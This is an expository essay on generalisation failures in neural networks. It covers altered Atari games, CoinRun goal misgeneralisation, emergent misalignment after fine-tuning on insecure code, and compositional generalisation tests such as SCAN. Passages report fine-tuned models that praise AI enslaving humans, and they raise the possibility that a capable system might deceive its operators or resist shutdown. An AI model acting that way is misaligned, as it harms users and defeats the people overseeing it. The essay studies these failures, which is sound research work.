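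Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that models with higher accuracy on familiar data can even do worse on changed data. Wrong labels in the training data, together with many irrelevant features, can be enough to cause this. A model can fit a wrong label by relying on irrelevant details, which may do little harm until those details change. A hospital choosing between two such models needs to test them on a sample of its own slides with correct diagnoses, because the published test scores can't settle the choice.

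## Playing video games whose layout has changed

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into rows of bricks, earning points for each brick the ball destroys. Someone who can play Breakout will hardly notice if the paddle sits a few pixels higher, but some networks trained on the game do badly after a change this small. Researchers disagree about whether to blame deep learning itself or the way these networks were trained.

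### How a network learns from reward

A game-playing network takes in the last few screen images and puts out a probability for each possible action, such as moving left or right. A program picks an action with those probabilities, and the game responds with a new image and perhaps some points. Training tries to increase the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

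G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

If γ is 0.999, a reward of 10 that arrives 300 steps later than an immediate one adds about 7.4 to the return.

Points often arrive long after the action that earned them, so training needs a way to tell good actions from lucky ones. Two common methods, A3C and PPO, train an actor and a critic together. The actor chooses the actions, and the critic estimates V, the expected return from the current screen. Training makes the chosen actions more probable on similar screens if the actual return is higher than V, and less probable if it is lower.

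These updates depend only on screens, actions and rewards. If the paddle is at the same height in every training game, a network that reacts to particular pixel patterns can get as much reward as one that predicts where the ball will land.

### Breakout with a raised paddle

Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained A3C on standard Breakout and then tested it on changed versions without further training. In one version, they raised the paddle by a few pixels. In another, they put a wall in the middle of the screen, so the player had to aim around it. In a third, they replaced the bricks with a single target that moved to a random place whenever the ball hit it.

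A3C averaged 0.6 points with the raised paddle, 9.6 with the wall and 6.8 with the moving target. The Schema Network, the researchers' own system, averaged 41.4, 35.2 and 21.4 in the same three versions. It learns rules of the form "if these conditions hold now, this will happen next", such as that a ball touching the paddle bounces upwards, or that a ball touching a brick brings a reward. To play, it starts from a possible reward and searches backwards for actions that would lead to it. Raising the paddle changes none of these rules, so the system can use them to make a new plan.

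The Schema Network had an advantage because it received a list of the objects on the screen instead of raw images. The researchers therefore gave a second A3C network extra information about the objects. Its average with the raised paddle rose to 11.1, but it did no better with the wall or the moving target.

Kansky and colleagues did not report A3C's score on standard Breakout, so it is unclear how far its scores fell. They also trained it on only 200,000 frames, whereas Atari experiments commonly use 200 million, so it may have played poorly to begin with.

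### Did the network have a concept of a wall?

In *Deep Learning* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus used these results in a list of ten concerns about deep learning. A widely watched video had credited an earlier Atari network with realising that the best way to win at Breakout is to dig a tunnel through the bricks. Marcus objected that the network didn't understand what a tunnel or a wall is. He thought it had only learned what to do in a narrow set of situations it had practised heavily, and that the failures on changed versions showed how superficial this learning was.

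A3C lacked the concept of a wall, if having that concept means coping with walls wherever they appear. But its training never included a wall in the middle of the screen, so it had no chance to learn what such a wall does. We therefore can't tell from the Breakout tests whether deep networks are unable to learn the concept or whether this training didn't require it.

Marcus's opponents could therefore reply that narrow training produces narrow skill. Schilling, Ritter and Ohl (2019), in *From Crystallized Adaptivity to Fluid Adaptivity in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace part of the problem to the tasks researchers choose. They argue that AI research began with static problems, whereas animals face constantly changing surroundings. A walking insect rarely keeps a fixed gait on rough ground, because it must adjust to each foothold. They do not think more varied tasks are enough, and also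 recommend building controllers from interacting modules, such as one for each leg.

### More levels, better play

To test the reply, researchers need a game in which they can control how much the training varies. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced one called CoinRun. The character starts at the far left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle is fatal, and the coin is the only reward. A program generates each level from a number, so the supply of levels is practically endless.

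Cobbe and colleagues trained networks on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on an unlimited supply, keeping the total amount of play the same. They tested the networks on new levels from the same generator. The table shows the percentage of levels in which the network reached the coin, for a simple network with three image-processing layers and a deeper one.

| Training levels | Simple network, training levels | Simple network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
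|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 98 | 85 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks had nearly perfect scores on those levels but failed on a third of new ones. After training on 16,000, they did almost as well on new levels as in training. The deeper network did about as well on new levels after training on 2,000 levels as the simple one did with an unlimited supply of training levels. Regularisers also helped, but making the player's actions more random during training helped more.

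Other games needed even more variety. In a maze game where the network saw only its immediate surroundings, it solved 99 per cent of the 16,000 mazes it was trained on but only 87 per cent of new ones. The gap closed only with around 100,000 training mazes.

These results support the reply to Marcus, at least for new levels of the same kind. But the networks with an unlimited supply of CoinRun levels played about two million of them, far more than any person would need to learn the game. The generator also always put the coin at the right-hand end, so the new levels could not test whether a network would cope with a coin anywhere else.

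### Atari games made easier

Most tests of changed games make the game harder, so a lower score may just reflect the added difficulty. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, mostly made games easier, or changed them in ways that should not matter to a player. They overwrote parts of the game's memory while it ran, and tested networks trained only on the original games.

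Many scores collapsed when the games were changed. In Breakout, colouring the paddle and ball red cut a PPO network's score from 391 to 4, but colouring all the bricks red raised it slightly, to 413. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, stopping every car cut the PPO network's score from 31 to about 8.

Pong, a simple form of table tennis, shows how such failures can arise. The computer opponent moves up and down with the ball, so the opponent's position reveals the ball's height. Members of the team had already found that networks use this as a shortcut. In the easier version, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the network's paddle. The PPO network went from winning by 18 points to losing by 15. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced its choices would not have revealed the problem, because they highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would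 hope.

About 130 people recruited online also each played one of 15 games. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for another 15 minutes and an altered version for 15 more. Average scores were clearly higher on the altered version for 13 of the 15 games, slightly lower for one, and more noticeably lower for Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had a new layout. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks, because their weights were fixed, while people could keep learning as they played the altered game. But it does show that most of these changes made the games no harder for people.

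Some networks coped better than others. IMPALA, which used a more complex network, still averaged above the human expert level across the altered games, although it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games in the human study. Its Pong score fell only from 9 to 6, and it crossed the road slightly better when the cars were stationary than in the original game. New colours hardly affected networks that received lists of objects instead of images, but most changes to the gameplay still greatly reduced their scores. This suggests the Schema Network's success in Breakout did not come from its list of objects alone.

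The problem persists in newer tests. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rewrote more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can change their rules directly. They measured the change in a network's performance as

change = [(S′ − R′) − (S − R)] / |S − R|

where S and S′ are its scores on the original and altered games, and R and R′ are the scores of random play. A result of −1 means that the network plays the altered game no better than at random. PPO networks trained on 15 original games did worse on most of the altered versions, including easier ones.

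Delfosse and colleagues warn that some alterations change the aim of the game or the best strategy, so not every drop in performance shows poor generalisation. Their networks started from random weights and learned only one game each. The results are therefore little evidence about large models with broader training, which researchers have tested on interactive puzzle games.

### The agent that ran past the coin

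Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) later found a different kind of failure in CoinRun, which they reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents (networks that choose actions) on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach, the agents still dodged monsters and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

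Such an agent sometimes hits the coin by accident, so its success rate can be misleading. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the usual training collected the moved coin in 59 per cent of levels, only slightly above the baseline of 55.5 per cent for collecting it in passing. The agent did not seek out the coin, and learning to avoid monsters and lava could explain the small difference.

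Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. It differs from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or dies, and from a badly chosen reward. In the Atari game Kangaroo, for example, the player is supposed to rescue a baby kangaroo, but networks learn to punch monkeys instead because the game gives points for it. In CoinRun, by contrast, the designers rewarded the agent only for collecting the coin, which was exactly what they wanted it to do.

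Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of failure by comparing two explanations of a player's moves, that it was pursuing a goal or that it was following fixed reactions to what was in front of it. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low but the moves are more probable if the player was pursuing a goal. In a simple grid world, this method gave a probability of over 99.9 per cent that a player heading efficiently for the wrong square was pursuing a goal. The probability was about 7 per cent for a player that had memorised a route and wandered about when it started elsewhere. The calculation is impractical for complex games, so in CoinRun the researchers inferred the goal from the player's behaviour.

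### Why training could not separate the goals

Suppose we had rewarded the agent for reaching the end of the level instead of collecting the coin. The coin was at the end of every training level, so the agent would have received the same reward at the same moment. With the same random choices, every adjustment to the weights would also have been the same, and the two training runs would have produced identical networks. More training on such levels could not have taught the agent which goal we meant.

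What the agent learns in such a case depends on its inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to favour goals that are easier to learn, perhaps because they involve simpler features or because the agent makes progress towards them more often. For example, "go right" is a simpler goal than "find the coin, wherever it is".

Even "reach the end" was an inexact description. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times. The critic, however, gave its highest values to screens where the agent was just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to these values. So the actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the intended goal.

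Sometimes even people can't tell from the training levels what the right goal is. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, which is a mistake only if the designers cared about shape rather than colour.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal when that goal doesn't coincide perfectly with the intended one in training. In another maze game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

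### A few varied levels can be enough

In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels made agents much more likely to go for the moved coin in the test, and more such levels helped further. An agent that runs past the coin on those levels misses the reward, so training can distinguish the two goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another team placed coins anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and the resulting agents could find coins anywhere in a level.

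A little variety in training is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within a small region in the top right corner, the agents still tended to head for that corner. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

Training can make better use of rare levels by selecting those with high regret, which is the best achievable return minus the return the agent gets. An agent that always runs to the end has almost no regret on ordinary CoinRun levels, but high regret on levels where the coin is elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested this approach in three kinds of game. In a maze game where the cheese was usually in the corner, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned to go for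 the cheese when 1 per cent of the available levels had it elsewhere. At some proportions of these rare levels, the regret-based methods succeeded but choosing levels at random failed.

However, regret-based selection can only pick from levels the designers have made possible. Someone must first notice that the coin is always at the end of the level. Developers face the same problem with "saferous" behaviour.

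### What this means for trust

Cobbe and colleagues' best agents reached the coin in 98 per cent of new levels, which is almost perfect generalisation by the usual standard of a held-out test set. But an agent could get that score while ignoring the coin. A high test score is therefore evidence that an agent is competent under the test's conditions, but it is evidence that the agent has learned the right goal only if the test includes cases where the intended goal and its likely substitutes require different actions.

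The difference matters because competence can make a wrong goal more harmful. A robot that cannot find its way around an unfamiliar warehouse will probably stop or bump into something. One that navigates perfectly but delivers to the wrong place can make many wrong deliveries before anyone notices. Langosco and colleagues raise the possibility that a highly capable system with the wrong goal might deceive its operators or keep them from shutting it down. The CoinRun agents show only that a correct reward and excellent skills do not guarantee that an agent has learned the intended goal, and they offer no evidence of deception or resistance to shutdown.

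### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models can also generalise in unwanted ways, but with them narrow training sometimes changes behaviour far too broadly. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe experiments they first released in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code containing a security flaw that no comment pointed out.

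As intended, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new programming tasks. But it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or offered harmful advice. On eight selected questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful in ways its developers did not intend, compared with none for the original GPT-4o and about 50 per cent for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

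Comparisons with other fine-tuned models suggest that the apparent intention behind the code matters. The effect did not appear in models fine-tuned on secure code, or in models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Only unrequested flaws fit the pattern of an assistant that harms its users. The training examples containing them were therefore consistent with both a narrow lesson, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "be malicious", and the models partly learned the broad one.

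The effect also occurs with training data other than code and in models from more than one company. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Every set caused broad misalignment, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more than obviously wrong ones. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that fine-tuning on insecure code also made two GPT models and two large Qwen models less aligned.

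### Disputed explanations

One explanation is that language models learn to imitate many kinds of character from their training text, and fine-tuning on harmful answers strengthens an unpleasant one. The work on persona features found a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponds to a toxic persona. Fine-tuning on insecure code strengthened this pattern, which then also became active on unrelated questions. Other researchers have reduced the misalignment by strengthening or weakening such patterns, which suggests that the patterns help cause it.

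*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training and exposes bad behaviour that was already there. Betley and colleagues tested whether the effect requires safety training by fine-tuning a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant. The base model also became misaligned when fine-tuned on insecure code, but not on secure code. Erosion therefore can't be the whole explanation, although it may contribute in models that have had safety training.

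A weakness of this evidence is that some answers are hard to classify. The fine-tuned base model answered every question with code, so Betley and colleagues had to put their questions inside a programming task. An answer that uses a flaw in a web page to display "join my cult" can count as insecure code or as misalignment. They filtered out answers that merely contained insecure code, but they advise caution about the exact rates.

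They also distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralisation, because the harmful answers cover many subjects and don't seem to serve any one goal. The CoinRun agent ran right every time, whereas fine-tuned GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to the selected questions more than half the time. But both are failures of generalisation, because the training data supported more than one generalisation and the network learned one that its developers did not intend.

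Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that some questions bring out much more misalignment than others. They could partly predict which ones from the model's internal activity on each question before the narrow fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues found more misalignment when they asked GPT-4o to answer in a code format, which resembled the fine-tuning data. Some models that had seemed unaffected gave misaligned answers only when asked for this format.

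Earlier experiments suggested that mixing harmless examples into the fine-tuning data prevents emergent misalignment unless at least 75 per cent of the code examples are insecure. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested such mixtures on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The DeepSeek model appeared aligned on the standard questions whatever the proportion of insecure code. But when the instructions before the question mentioned coding, it gave misaligned answers, and did so more often as the proportion rose. The GPT models showed the same pattern under coding instructions. A developer who has diluted bad data in this way needs to test the model with prompts that resemble those data, because ordinary questions may not reveal the misalignment.

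## Following new combinations of known words

Someone who knows what "jump" means and can follow the instruction "walk twice" can also follow "jump twice", even if they have never heard it before. This is a different kind of novelty from a raised paddle or a moved coin, because every part is familiar and only the combination is new. Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation. People depend on it constantly, since a language has far more sentences than anyone could learn one by one. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether neural networks are capable of it.

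### The 1988 argument

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn published *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, which criticised neural networks as models of the mind. They observed that any English speaker who knows how to say that John loves the girl also knows how to say that the girl loves John. They called this property systematicity, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others.

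A tourist can memorise the phrase-book entry for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and still not know how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers who can say one can say the other, so they must have learned something other than a list of sentences. If they have learned words and a rule for combining them, such as noun phrase + verb + noun phrase, the same knowledge lets them produce both "John loves the girl" and "The girl loves John". The words must also mean roughly the same thing in each sentence, which is the principle of compositionality. Idioms are the exception, since knowing "kick" and "bucket" does not help someone understand "kicked the bucket".

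Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, because anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They concluded that thoughts must consist of reusable parts, much like the symbols in a computer program. In the networks they had in mind, one unit might stand for "John loves the girl" and another for "the girl loves John", and a network could have the first unit without the second. Such a network could also draw a conclusion from premises with one, three or five parts but not from premises with two, four or six, whereas real minds don't have gaps like that.

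They accepted that a network could behave systematically. A designer could build only networks that have both units, but would then have to explain why networks in nature always have both too. The only mechanism they knew of that would explain this was a system of symbols and rules. A network could implement such a system, as a computer's circuits run a program, but then the symbols and rules would explain how the mind works, and the network would only be the hardware.

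Some researchers rejected this description of networks. Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that researchers had already made numerous attempts to give networks structured representations. Others thought that structure could emerge from learning. A network that has to handle many sentences might learn to treat words as reusable parts because this works better than storing each sentence separately.

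Symbol systems do not guarantee systematicity either. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) acknowledge in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that someone could write a grammar in which "John" may only be the subject of a sentence. But they argue that such a grammar would be more complicated than the ordinary one, so symbol systems are systematic by default. In machine learning terms, this is a claim about inductive bias. The simplest solution for a symbol system covers all the combinations, whereas the solution a network finds most easily may not.

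### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned this thought experiment into a test called SCAN. A network reads a command in simplified English and has to write out the corresponding actions. There are 13 words, six actions and 20,910 possible commands. One of them is

"jump opposite left and walk thrice" → LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

"Opposite left" means turning left twice before acting, "thrice" means doing the action three times, and "and" joins the two parts in order. "Around left" means turning left and then acting, with both steps done four times.

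They trained recurrent networks of 180 different designs. These networks read one word at a time and were then the dominant type in machine translation. They divided the commands into training and test sets in several ways. The table gives the percentage of test commands for which the networks produced exactly the right actions. The middle column shows results for the design that did best on each test, and the last column shows results for the design that did best overall.

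| Test commands | Best design for this test | Best design overall |
|---|---|---|
| A random 20 per cent of all commands | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8 | 13.8 |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3 | 90.0 |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" alone | 1.2 | 0.08 |

The networks did well on the random split even with little training data. After training on only 4 per cent of the commands, the best overall design got about 93 per cent of the others right. But most of the test commands were new only in how they joined two familiar halves.

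In the "add jump" split, the networks learned every combination of the other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run opposite left", but learned "jump" only by itself, so the action JUMP occurred in the answer to just one training command. They then failed on almost every combination with "jump". The same procedure worked much better for "turn left", probably because the action LTURN also occurs in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so the networks had seen it combined with other actions.

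The networks succeeded with "turn left" but still made strange errors. One carried out "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". It is hard to imagine a person who understands the first command but not the second.

### Was the test fair?

The training data for "add jump" fit two hypotheses. Either "jump" combines with other words as "walk" does, or it can only stand alone. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes the networks' failure to memorising a pattern that really was in the training set. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin had similarly learned a pattern that held in training. People choose the first hypothesis because they already know that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking, whereas a network with random initial weights starts without that knowledge.

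Lake and Baroni anticipated this objection and added some combinations with "jump" to the training data. The network got 38 per cent of the other combinations right after training with eight of them, 78 per cent with 16 and 88 per cent with 32. Lack of evidence was therefore part of the problem, but a person would hardly need 32 examples to see that "jump" is a verb like any other.

The length split is also hard to interpret because it tests a missing combination as well as length. "Walk around left thrice" takes 24 actions, so no command of this form could appear in a training set that stopped at 22. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that about 80 per cent of the test commands contain this pattern. Some errors came from the networks stopping too early. When Lake and Baroni forced them to produce the right number of actions, the best score rose from 20.8 to 60.2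 per cent.

A small translation system showed a similar weakness. Its training data included 1,000 copies of the sentence "I am daxy" with a made-up French translation, but it correctly translated only one of eight simple variations, such as "you are daxy" and "he is not daxy". It got all eight right for "tired", which appeared in 80 different constructions in the training data.

Researchers soon improved the scores by changing the networks. A recurrent network that processed grammar and meaning separately did substantially better than others on "add jump". According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks, which are more common in image recognition, also did better, but their errors still followed no clear rule. Such results don't settle whether structure can emerge from learning, because a designer who separates grammar from meaning has supplied some of the structure.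 Experiments that kept an ordinary network and changed its training data are more relevant to that question.

### An agent that can move around

In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) suspected that tests like SCAN make networks look worse than they are, because the training is so unlike a child's experience. They trained an agent with standard components in a simulated three-dimensional room, which it saw from a first-person view, and gave it short written instructions.

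The agent learned to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. When the researchers then asked it to lift the others, it did so almost perfectly. In a harder version, it learned to lift every object but to put only some of them on a bed or a tray. It then put the remaining objects in the right place more than 90 per cent of the time. Carrying out each instruction took dozens of small movements, although the simulated physics made lifting much the same for every object.

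To find out what helped the agent generalise, Hill and colleagues built the same kind of task in a flat grid that the agent viewed from above. After practising putting only three objects on the bed, the agent in the room succeeded with new objects 63 per cent of the time and the agent in the grid 40 per cent. When they changed the grid so that the view moved with the agent, its score rose to 60 per cent. The wording and logic of the task had not changed, but the agent now always occupied the same position in its field of view, which may have made it easier to separate what it was doing from where it was.

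Movement also helped. One network followed instructions such as "find a red ball" by choosing between two objects in a still picture. It was right 80 per cent of the time for new combinations of colour and shape. An agent with nearly the same network that could walk towards the objects was right every time. Moving gave it views of each object from many angles, which amounts to more varied training data.

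Negation was harder. The agent was trained to "find" every object, but to find something that is "not" a given object for only some of them. With two objects in the room, guessing would give 50 per cent. After training with six negated words, the agent was right for 40 per cent of new ones, so it tended to go to the object it should have avoided. With 40 words it reached 60 per cent, and with 100 words 78 per cent. The researchers suspect that the agent with six words had learned "not a box" as a list of the other five objects, which works in training but doesn't give "not" a general meaning.

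These results favour the view that systematic behaviour can emerge from learning, and they resemble those from CoinRun, where more varied levels led to better play on new ones. But they also show that systematic behaviour emerges by degrees. With a score of 78 per cent, the agent had neither learned a full rule for "not" nor just memorised a list of examples, and the researchers say it was far from fully systematic.

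### Practice with thousands of small languages

Six years after SCAN, Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, reported meeting the 1988 challenge. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains a network on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. The network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with only about 1.4 million weights.

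A program generated 100,000 training episodes, each with its own miniature language of seven invented words, four for coloured circles and three for operations on them. In one such language, "dax" means red and "lug" means blue, "dax fep" means red red red, and "dax kiki lug" means blue red, because "kiki" swaps the two sides. The network received 14 phrases with their translations and had to translate others. Memorising the words did not help, because their meanings changed in the next episode, so the network had to infer them from the examples in its input, which is a form of in-context learning.

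The researchers gave 25 people the same kind of task with a language reserved for testing. They answered 80.7 per cent of the questions correctly, and 72.5 per cent of those whose answers were longer than any in the examples. The network, with its weights now fixed, scored 82.4 and 77.8 per cent. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as treating every word as a colour. The match is close partly because the researchers had deliberately included human-like mistakes in the target answers, about as often as people made them. When the researchers took the network's most probable answer each time instead of sampling, the best of ten training runs answered every question correctly.

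A version of the method also reached 99.8 per cent accuracy on the "add jump" split of SCAN, where the same transformer with ordinary training got less than 1 per cent right. The researchers switched the meanings of words between episodes, so that the network had to practise using a word after seeing it in a single example. But the network with meta-learning failed on every command in the length split.

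### What the network had practised

One objection is that the test languages were very similar to the training languages. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, examined 200 languages that Lake and Baroni had held back to test the network. If we ignore which word stands for which colour or operation, 179 of them had a combination of operations that had already occurred in training. The network may therefore have memorised the combinations and learned only to attach the right words to them. It also made unsystematic errors, such as treating a word that meant "twice" as if it meant "thrice". In the worst episode it got only 41 per cent of the answers right.

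Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the network that Lake and Baroni had reported as perfectly systematic. They kept the language and examples from the human experiment, but asked the network to translate 100 new phrases. They tried every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right for 51 of the phrases and always wrong for 25. For the rest, whether it was right depended on which words stood for which colours, although this should make no difference. It translated one phrase correctly 62 per cent of the time when the new colour was green, but only 16 per cent when it was yellow.

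The network's limits also matched those of its training. Every operation in the training languages produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn a new word for repeating a circle two to eight times, though less reliably for the higher numbers. It couldn't learn a word for repeating it nine times, or even one for leaving it as it was. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained another network without operations that produced four circles, it could not reliably learn to repeat a circle four times. This is very close to the mind that Fodor and Pylyshyn had thought absurd, which handles one, three and five but not two, four and six.

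Nobody has given people these extra phrases, so we don't know how much better they would do. People were wrong on about a fifth of the original questions. Still, it would be very surprising if someone who could learn words for "three times" and "five times" couldn't learn one for "four times".

Lake and Baroni had conceded much of this in their own article, concluding that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the phrases are new, but does not by itself extend to new kinds of episode. Meta-learning therefore widens the training distribution from a single language to a family of languages, but the network is unreliable outside that family and sometimes within it.

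### Language models and new combinations

Large language models were trained on a much larger family of tasks. By 2022, they could solve SCAN with the right prompt and no change to their weights. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) did this by having a model break a command into simpler ones. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example of "look around right thrice and walk twice", which becomes "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". The model translates these in order, with its earlier answers added to the prompt. *Induced Natural Language Rationales and Interleaved Markup Tokens Enable Extrapolation* (2022) reports that this method scored 99.7 per cent on the length split, compared with 8.2 per cent for a fine-tuned GPT-3.

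The people who wrote the prompts deserve some of the credit. They included eight examples of how to take a command apart and 14 of how to translate the pieces, for a language with only 20 grammatical rules. Chollet would call this borrowed knowledge, since the developers had already worked out how the commands fit together. Models with less specific help did worse. In *The Curse of CoT* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o got less than 85 per cent of SCAN right with each of four prompting methods, and ordinary step-by-step reasoning did no better than answering directly.

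SCAN has also been public since 2017, so its commands and answers may be in newer models' training data. Miniature languages with invented words are a better test, because researchers can make up new ones at any time. Goodale and Mascarenhas note that GPT-4 scored 58 per cent on Lake and Baroni's task with coloured circles, well below the human participants. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score is a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

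Recent work has focused on which kinds of training help models recombine what they know. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) used several tests of recombination to compare two ways of training a model. Models trained to imitate correct answers word by word relied too heavily on combinations that were common in training. Models rewarded only for the final answer did better on new combinations, especially complex ones.

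*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) varied the combinations used in training. It stresses that a model needs to see each operation in every position where it may later occur, along with a sufficient variety of combinations. Including different but equivalent combinations also helps. Adding these to the fine-tuning data of two small language models, Gemma 3-1B and Llama 3-8B, significantly improved their ability to predict the output of computer code. The test was an existing programming benchmark, so the effect is not confined to artificial commands. This result does not show how far the effect applies to much larger models.

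### How much of the argument survives

Neural networks can follow new combinations of familiar words, contrary to the popular version of the 1988 argument. Hill's agent did so, as did the network trained with meta-learning, and language models did so on SCAN with a helpful prompt. But Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves argued that nothing in a network's design ensures that it will, and the evidence since then supports them. Lake and Baroni's transformer failed on 99 per cent of the "add jump" commands after ordinary training and on 0.2 per cent after meta-learning, so the result depended on the training even though the design was the same.

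Their further claim, that only a symbol system could explain why minds are systematic, now looks much weaker. They asked for a mechanism that would make minds systematic as a rule, and learning from varied experience is a plausible candidate. Agents understood "not" better when they had practised it with more words, and the SCAN networks used "jump" better when they had seen it in more combinations. Children hear most common words in many combinations, so something similar may happen in people. But nobody has shown that varied experience is enough to make a learner fully systematic, and the networks that can repeat a circle three or five times but not four suggest that it often isn't.

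Even a network without gaps would not satisfy Goodale and Mascarenhas. They imagine a language with only four sentences, all of which every speaker knows. A list of the four sentences would reproduce what the speakers can do, but it wouldn't explain why nobody knows just three of them. They distinguish generalisation, which concerns behaviour, from systematicity, which concerns why the behaviour has no gaps. If they are right, describing human flexibility as generalisation leaves out something a theory of the mind should explain.

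Even people who only want to use a system need to understand how it works, because they can't test every combination of words and have to infer from the cases they have tried to the ones they haven't. If a program applies explicit rules, users can predict what it will do with "jump twice" by checking the rule for "twice" and the meaning of "jump". The same inference is risky with a network. In Goodale and Mascarenhas's tests, Lake and Baroni's network could translate phrases of the form "blue surround blue after blue thrice", but it often went wrong when the first "blue" became "red".

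## Losing a game one has learned to win

Unlike the new commands in SCAN, a change of goal can contradict what a person or network has already learned. Someone who has learned to win a video game can try to lose it as soon as a friend suggests it, although losing means avoiding everything that used to earn points.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) used the Atari game Frostbite to challenge AI to show this ability. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes, dodges bears and geese, and must enter the finished igloo before time runs out. After about 924 hours of practice, a deep Q-network (DQN) scored less than 10 per cent of what a professional player scored after about two hours. Improved versions soon reached 96 per cent of the professional's score, so such networks could learn to win at Frostbite.

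The rest of the challenge concerned goals. Lake and colleagues asked readers to imagine playing for the lowest possible score, getting as close as possible to 300 points without going over, touching every ice floe exactly once, or beating a friend by only a little so as not to embarrass them. People can start on any of these straight away. Lake and colleagues expected a DQN to fail badly without retraining. They reported no experiment, but the prediction follows from how a DQN works.

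### Why the old skill is little help

For each possible action, a DQN estimates Q, the total future reward from taking that action and playing well from then on. A program then picks the action with the highest Q. The network's input doesn't specify the goal, so users can't indicate to the network that the goal has changed.

We could try picking the action with the lowest Q instead. This works in a game with a single decision, because that action earns the fewest points. It may fail in a longer game, because Q is calculated as if the player goes back to playing well on the next move. Q is even less useful to someone who wants to stop just short of 300 points.

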